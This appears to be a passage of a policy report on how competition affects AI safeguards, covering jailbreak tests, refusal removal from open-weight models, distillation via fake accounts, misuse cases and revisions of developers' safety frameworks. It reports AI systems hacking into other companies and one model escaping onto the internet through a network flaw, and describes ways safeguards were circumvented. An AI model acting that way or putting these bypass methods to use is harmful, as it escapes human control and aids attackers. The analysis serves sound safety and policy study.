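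Tests by Anthropic and CAISI using ExploitBench tasks allow a rough comparison between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 exchanges, by which point the model had often done some of the work. In CAISI's test, which allowed up to 300 exchanges, GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten tasks.

People soon disagreed over what counted as a jailbreak. After a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only persuaded the model to continue despite its refusals, and that the separate classifiers against the most dangerous uses still worked. Researchers at Amazon also reported that they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded to their report with an order that led Anthropic to suspend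 the model for everyone for over two weeks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models found the same flaws and could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a great deal at stake in the dispute.

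Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of a scale that Anthropic drafted after the dispute, so the statement does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

### What strict safeguards cost users

Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards hard to break partly by blocking requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger than for any earlier model. A larger margin makes a disguised harmful request less likely to get through, but it also turns away more legitimate users.

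Safeguards can block a large share of legitimate requests, as they did in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. An update in August cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use it for much of their research. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

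A standard refusal test picks up almost none of this. In the pre-release results, Fable 5 refused only 0.01 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through Anthropic's API and 0.49 per cent in its consumer app. The test covers 16 policy areas, of which dangerous biology would be only a small part. It also counts refusals, so it usually misses cases where a question goes to a weaker model and the user still gets an answer. Users are much better off with that answer than with none, but it doesn't come from the model they chose.

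Even an accurate classifier will block many legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 comes from someone dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those requests while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 from dangerous people and 9,999 legitimate ones. Anthropic can reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked by training the classifier to make finer distinctions, as it did in August, but some requests from dangerous and legitimate users look the same.

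That problem is worse in computer security. Companies pay specialists to break into their systems and find weaknesses to fix, and these specialists ask a model for much the same help as a criminal would. Anthropic is blocking most of this work on Fable 5 until it can better restrict it to people it trusts. The repair after Amazon's report also made the model flag routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this really hurts it with customers.

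Open-weight models don't impose these burdens on users who run them privately. A security tester whose request Fable 5 refuses can download GLM-5.2, which will help with exploits on the first request. Strict safeguards on hosted models therefore give some legitimate customers a reason to leave, as premise 3 predicts, though these tests don't measure how many do.

### How much a test can prove

A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail. A test without one proves less, but it is possible to say how much. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

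P = e^(−rT)

If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r an hour, the chance of finding none in T hours falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. After T hours without success, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that r is below 3/T. For the roughly 1,000 hours of the public competition, that limit is 0.003 an hour, or one universal jailbreak for every 333 hours of work. Ten people working 40 hours a week would work 333 hours in less than a week.

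The real rate may be far lower. But ruling out a rate of one in 3,330 hours would take about 10,000 hours of testing without a success, and a popular model's attackers can easily spend more time than its testers. The formula also assumes that later attackers are no better than the testers and that nobody learns from earlier attempts. Both assumptions are doubtful. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually.

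A hosted model's safeguards have to hold only until the developer notices an attack and fixes the weakness, so a few days of resistance can be valuable if monitoring is good. This advantage shrinks if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues point out that several studies have used developers' own fine-tuning services to bring out harmful behavior.

An open-weight model's safeguards have to hold for as long as anyone wants to use the model, against methods that did not exist when it was tested. GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a test can become outdated. Z.AI says the model's hacking gains came from post-training alone. If so, GLM-5.2's published weights already provided the starting point for those gains, but a test of GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed this. Few outsiders have Z.AI's skill and computing power, but a worst-case test has to estimate what a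 group with those resources could do with the weights, including after testing ends.

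## Recorded cases of restrictions being circumvented

Testers have shown that people with enough skill can get past most safeguards. It is harder to find out how often this happens outside of testing. Most of the evidence comes from website listings, from developers who see only their own customers, and from governments that don't reveal their sources.

### Open-weight models with their refusals removed

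Hugging Face is a popular website for sharing AI models. In May 2026 it listed over 6,000 models that people had modified with one widely used technique to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 a few months later.

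Those numbers are counts of listings, and people often upload the same model in several sizes or formats. They also exclude models that nobody shared and models altered in other ways. NCITE, a US counterterrorism research group, found that Hugging Face has more models altered with this technique than models altered in other ways, so including the second group would probably less than double the total.

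Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote a free program, released in 2025, that automates the process. He told the Financial Times, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are Weidmann's own, and the number of users could be far below 13 million because one person or an automated system can download the same model many times.

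The newspaper's own test is better evidence of how quickly restrictions can be removed. The newspaper removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Weidmann says he did the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that removing refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Schwartz has a commercial interest in saying so, because Alice sells protection against such misuse, but the newspaper's result supports his claim that removing refusals has become easy.

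A $400 laptop can run only the smaller open-weight models, though, which are much weaker than the largest ones. In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, altered models answered questions about biological weapons and malware. This shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers were correct or hard to find elsewhere.

Very little is known about what people do with these models on their own machines. WXXI News reported that several people on X said they had made pornography with altered models, and that someone in a chat room that supports the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. Security researchers and police also have legitimate uses for altered models. Download figures don't show how many users fall into each of these groups.

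Weidmann objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep his program available in case hosting sites start deleting altered models. People like him would presumably remove refusals even if developers had no commercial rivals. This supports premise 2 of the argument for weakening containment, independently of premise 3.

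### How selling access gives away ability

Closed models don't have this problem, but their developers sell the models' answers, and a rival can use those answers to train its own model, a method called distillation. A model's reasoning steps are even more useful to copy, so Anthropic shows customers only a summary of them. A rival can also use the stronger closed model to write practice problems for its own weaker model or to grade that model's attempts.

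Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers there get around this with networks of fake accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic said it identified the developers from IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from industry partners.

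In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It gave counts for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Average per day in the September figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
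| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Copying may not have grown that much, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. The exchanges also served different purposes. Z.AI, which Anthropic calls by its Chinese name, Zhipu, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

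According to Anthropic, Moonshot also secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi models, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fake accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, so a typical account would not have stood out by volume.

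Banning accounts did not stop the copying. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Earlier, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival that can do this starts learning from each new model almost as soon as it is released, which helps explain how followers can keep up while spending less than the leaders.

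A model distilled from Claude can copy its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says its internal research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, distillation would still pass on some of the underlying ability even if a classifier blocked every dangerous question.

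Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to copy hacking ability from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic says Z.AI gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Z.AI then apparently turned to another American developer's leading model because its staff judged that model's safeguards to be weaker. It used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers. This is compatible with Z.AI's own account of GLM-5.3, since copying abilities from another model, known as distillation, can be part of post-training.

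### How far other evidence supports Anthropic

Anthropic has a strong interest in having these claims believed. Cheap copies could undercut it as it prepares to sell shares to the public, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that Chinese progress "in significant part" reflects abilities taken from American models, which would make the controls look more effective.

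Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024, and Google has documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory saying that six Chinese companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In response to earlier accusations, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

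Comparing the two lists gives a rough idea of how many developers remain unnamed. Anthropic named seven in September, the agencies named six, and five appear on both. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap between two separate catches:

N ≈ (7 × 6) / 5 = 8.4

Together the two lists contain eight developers, so by this estimate few are missing. But the method assumes that the lists are independent, and the agencies may well have used information from Anthropic, in which case the true number could be higher. Smaller developers are also less likely to appear on either list.

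### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

In the best-known accusation, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*). Much of the argument that followed was about dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
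|---|---|
| June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, then suspends it for more than two weeks |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available to the public again |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 21 July | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the government is examining whether Chinese models used stolen American technology |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| 23 July | A Moonshot employee ridicules the accusation |
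| 27 July | Moonshot's announced date for publishing the K3 weights |

Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the employee, Randy Xian, joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Xian dated the launch to 15 July, a day earlier than Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) did. Braden Hancock, co-founder of Snorkel AI, made the same point seriously, saying that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

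Both men counted from 1 July, when Fable 5 returned after its suspension, but customers had already used it in June. Even if Anthropic first released it on 1 June, the public had access for less than 31 days before K3's launch, excluding the suspension. That is far too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it might be long enough to improve a nearly finished one, since developers can add distilled examples in the last stages of training.

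Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubted the accusation for a different reason. He said on a podcast that distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and training relies more on trial and error. He argued that if copying answers were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its answers. This is a good argument that distillation isn't the whole explanation, but distillation could still have helped.

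There is also some evidence that K3 learned from Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 calls itself Claude. It also reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, which found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. However, this evidence doesn't show whether K3 learned from Fable 5 or from older Claude models. K3 could also have picked up some of this behaviour from Claude's answers that people have posted online.

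Anthropic's September report supports the general accusation better than the specific one, that Moonshot copied Fable. It describes a large campaign by Moonshot between May and July, but says the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus models. The only distillation case it mentions involving Fable is an attempt by Z.AI. Anthropic's head of public policy had thanked Kratsios for speaking out in July, but the company's report seven weeks later did not make the claim about Moonshot and Fable. The government may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, for example about exchanges that Moonshot bought from resellers, but it did not publish any with the accusation.

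Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). It also declined to comment on the September report. Xian's joke addressed only Fable, so it doesn't answer the claims about Opus. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers on a large scale, but nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's ability came from them. Some experts reject the word "theft", because copyright doesn't protect a model's output.

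### Hacking with hosted models

Developers' reports of misuse give the most detail about what people do once they get past a safeguard. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and made public two months later. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation on its own.

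By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, worked in the same way. One Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. His AI agents monitored whether security products detected his malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. In another case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks on the account holder would not have revealed who was using the key.

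Safeguards had some effect in these cases. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building surveillance software, but did worse when individual requests looked harmless. Anthropic found no hacking through Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos models, and cites their stronger safeguards. This is limited evidence that the safeguards worked, because the report covers nine months and Fable 5 was on sale for less than three of them. Attackers may also have had no reason to switch if cheaper models were good enough.

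Bans can also come too late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

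### Biological research on Claude

In the same report, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could help someone make a weapon but could also have a legitimate purpose. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it did not name their countries or institutions. Omitting these details protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outside experts from checking how dangerous the work was.

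The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers, some of them at military institutions, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

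Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator was back within days. It treated refusals as a fault in the product, and within weeks it had changed the platform to send biology requests straight to models with looser restrictions. Claude had written much of the code. Customers did not have to find a less restricted model themselves.

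In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only two of its weakest models. The company judged that these models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and planning. This is the company's clearest example of a safeguard reducing the assistance someone received, although the classifiers did not stop the research.

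In the other cases, users got help without having to bypass the classifiers. Claude Opus 5 helped a customer of a reseller write an entire grant application about viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two researchers working on toxins also met little resistance, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to block experts studying new compounds.

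Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases suggest that experts can keep getting access to Claude from countries where Anthropic has forbidden it. The company says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

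### How much developers miss

Five detected cases of misuse would imply ten in total if the developer catches half of them, and 500 if it catches 1 per cent. Nobody outside the company knows which figure is closer. Developers probably detect the smallest share of misuse among careful users. The chikungunya platform, for example, sent requests through a service that kept no record of their content. It was discovered because one request took a different route and a classifier blocked it.

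Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals don't show how many people circumvented safety restrictions, because they include bans for breaking any of the company's terms, such as the rule on where customers may live, and one reseller can open thousands of accounts. The rise could come from more abuse, better detection or both. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed.

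Developers could catch more fake accounts by checking every customer's identity before selling access. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading American companies' efforts against misuse have had "mixed success", and that the companies have to weigh prevention against making their products easy to use.

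## What developers did to their own rules under competition

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do before training or selling a more dangerous model. They also publish revisions, so anyone can compare versions and see which promises became weaker. If competition makes restrictions costly to keep (premise 3), some promises should become weaker. But companies also change rules for other reasons, so their stated reasons and the timing also matter in judging whether competition led to a change.

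### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the framework, a model at the High level of risk must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

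To use the exception, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that changing its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it, which the framework says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), introduces the exception with the words "we may adjust our requirements", and critics seized on that line, Fortune (2025) reported.

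OpenAI's clause explicitly mentions rivals, so it is clearly connected to competition. It made a fixed requirement depend on other companies, although adopting it did not itself lower any safeguard.

The conditions also become easier to meet as capabilities spread. If the careless rival has published its weights, anyone can remove that model's refusals, so OpenAI needs very few safeguards to stay "more protective". The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet, because the more people already have a capability, the less OpenAI adds to the risk by offering it with fewer safeguards.

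Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the exception. When the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other developers' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly when this changes the decision.

The same revision dropped persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that it would handle it through its usage rules. This change also loosened the framework, but OpenAI's stated reason was unrelated to rivals.

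By August 2026, Z.AI had announced GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability was only months behind the frontier, and planned to publish the weights. This was a plausible trigger for the exception. OpenAI was tightening its own rules on hacking that month.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to text quoted by PC Gamer. The promise did not depend on what other developers did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says later versions up to 2.2 kept the main elements of the first.

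| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps that promise, but makes testing less frequent and weakens one trigger for stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Keep the main elements |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the promise with company plans, recommendations for the whole industry and commitments that depend on competitors |
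| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Version 3.4 still has the appendix on competitors |

In version 2.0, Anthropic also loosened rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. Under version 1.0, a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 required only more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify the stronger ones. Anthropic also moved full assessments from every three months to every six, saying that the shorter schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests.

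Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes competition between developers as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do, and a stricter list that it thinks the whole industry needs. It says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the measures on the stricter list.

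An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
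- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation in premise 3. In the race model discussed earlier, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and version 3.0 comes close to making that company policy.

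### Whether Anthropic could have kept its promise

Anthropic presents the change as replacing a rule it could not keep. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company acting alone would struggle to meet the requirements for future models. As an example of the last problem, it cites a report by the think tank RAND, which found that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

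But under the old policy, Anthropic was already supposed to stop training if it could not implement the safeguards. A company can always stop, but it may not be able to do so and stay among the leaders, so much of the impossibility Anthropic describes is due to competition. The RAND example is also stricter than anything in the new policy, whose industry-wide recommendations suggest security of roughly SL4.

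The problems with the tests are a weaker reason for dropping the promise, because Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model was dangerous. The uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it did not stop Anthropic from following its own rule.

Anthropic kept its existing protections, and says in version 3.0 that it will maintain or improve its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. For models that could help experts develop new weapons of this kind, it plans to extend those same protections to more types of request. What Anthropic promises to do on its own falls short of what it thinks safety requires, since it recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to overcome reliably.

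The company put more emphasis on rivals in its statements to the press. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider.

The timing fits this less well. Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". The company may even have been ahead at the time. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected the race to tighten,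 rather than because it was losing.

This is still the best evidence in any published framework that competition weakens rules, because Anthropic gave up a specific promise and named competition as a reason. Competition was probably not the only cause. A government requirement that every developer meet the old standard would have removed much of the problem, and Anthropic had hoped for one. The communications scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was leading the race by September, which makes it the competitor that other developers are trying to catch.

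### A customer that wants fewer limits

Pressure to loosen rules can also come from customers. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fell out over the company's limits on how its models may be used. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, but other parts of the government kept buying. The company later expanded its government business through an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

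Competition gives a customer like the Pentagon much of its power over AI developers. When a rival accepts looser terms, the customer can switch, and the more careful developer loses the contract. The customer would have to accept the limits or go without advanced AI if every capable developer insisted on them.

The dispute also complicates the last step of the argument, that restrictions weaken unless something outside the market maintains them. Governments are the most obvious candidate, but here a government opposed a developer's restrictions. Within the same state, an agency that buys AI for military use may want different rules from one that regulates it.

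### OpenAI slows down

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI repeatedly accepted delays to its most capable models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that its upcoming model Astra has Critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run of that type remains on hold |
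| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level |
| 20 September | A research model in training gets onto the internet, and OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra and publishes early guidelines for safety cases |
| 18 November | OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use |

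The first slowdown followed a written rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. But the framework was not fully ready. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, yet eleven days after the warning about Astra, the company was still promising to revise it for more capable models.

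The August pause applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards caused great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models. Meanwhile, Meta was speeding up, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

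IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes how a model exploited an error in the network settings in September to get limited access to the internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had broken in. The live detection is better evidence that the monitoring works than the replay is, because OpenAI designed the new system after studying the Hugging Face incident.

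These delays count against a simple version of premise 3, in which competition prevents any developer from stopping while others continue. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its AI had broken into another company, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts restraint in this situation, but not when other people would bear most of the harm.

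The August pause and the September halt were also short. Together they lasted 25 days, about a fifth of the four months by which open-weight models have typically trailed the frontier. Most of the new measures confine AI systems inside OpenAI's computers, so they do little to limit what customers can do. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to containment because it kept a capability from the public. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI held it back because its researchers raised safety concerns.

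A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. By November, OpenAI listed them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) among the processes it had introduced, and admitted that the new requirements slowed its releases. Putting safety cases into its published framework would make the change more convincing, because OpenAI can abandon an internal practice more quietly than a published rule.

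OpenAI later said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards that would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of ability.

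Measuring those levels would be difficult. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

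### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, but Anthropic already had reason to be careful. It had disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organizations.

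A six-week delay is substantial if, as Mathur reports, the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic accepted the delay without requiring its rivals to do the same. According to Tech Trenches, an earlier June pledge to slow down had applied only if every rival joined in.

Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, as Tech Trenches points out, because the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. However, in October Anthropic had told prospective investors in its share prospectus that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month. Lying in a prospectus is legally risky, which makes the delay more believable. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

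Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose about 7 per cent on the morning it made headlines. The rise is weak evidence of how they viewed the delay, because an index provider was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models earlier that month, so customers did not have to wait for anything they had been promised.

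Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The rule exempts safety and security research, and the company decides which research counts. Tech Trenches reasonably objects that no outsider can check this.

### Competing to look careful

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but thinks companies can also compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic has some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies added classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. But the companies faced many of the same risks and the same public concern, so they might have adopted similar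 rules anyway.

Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which gives others a reason to race. He considers its safety standards woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in rivals copying them if they also copy its speed.

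In November, OpenAI published its proposal for limits a few hours after Amodei published his plans for legislation, according to InfoCom. Rivalry over reputation may partly explain the timing. Such statements require little sacrifice, but by then both companies had also delayed a training run, which requires more.

### Z.AI's two-week wait

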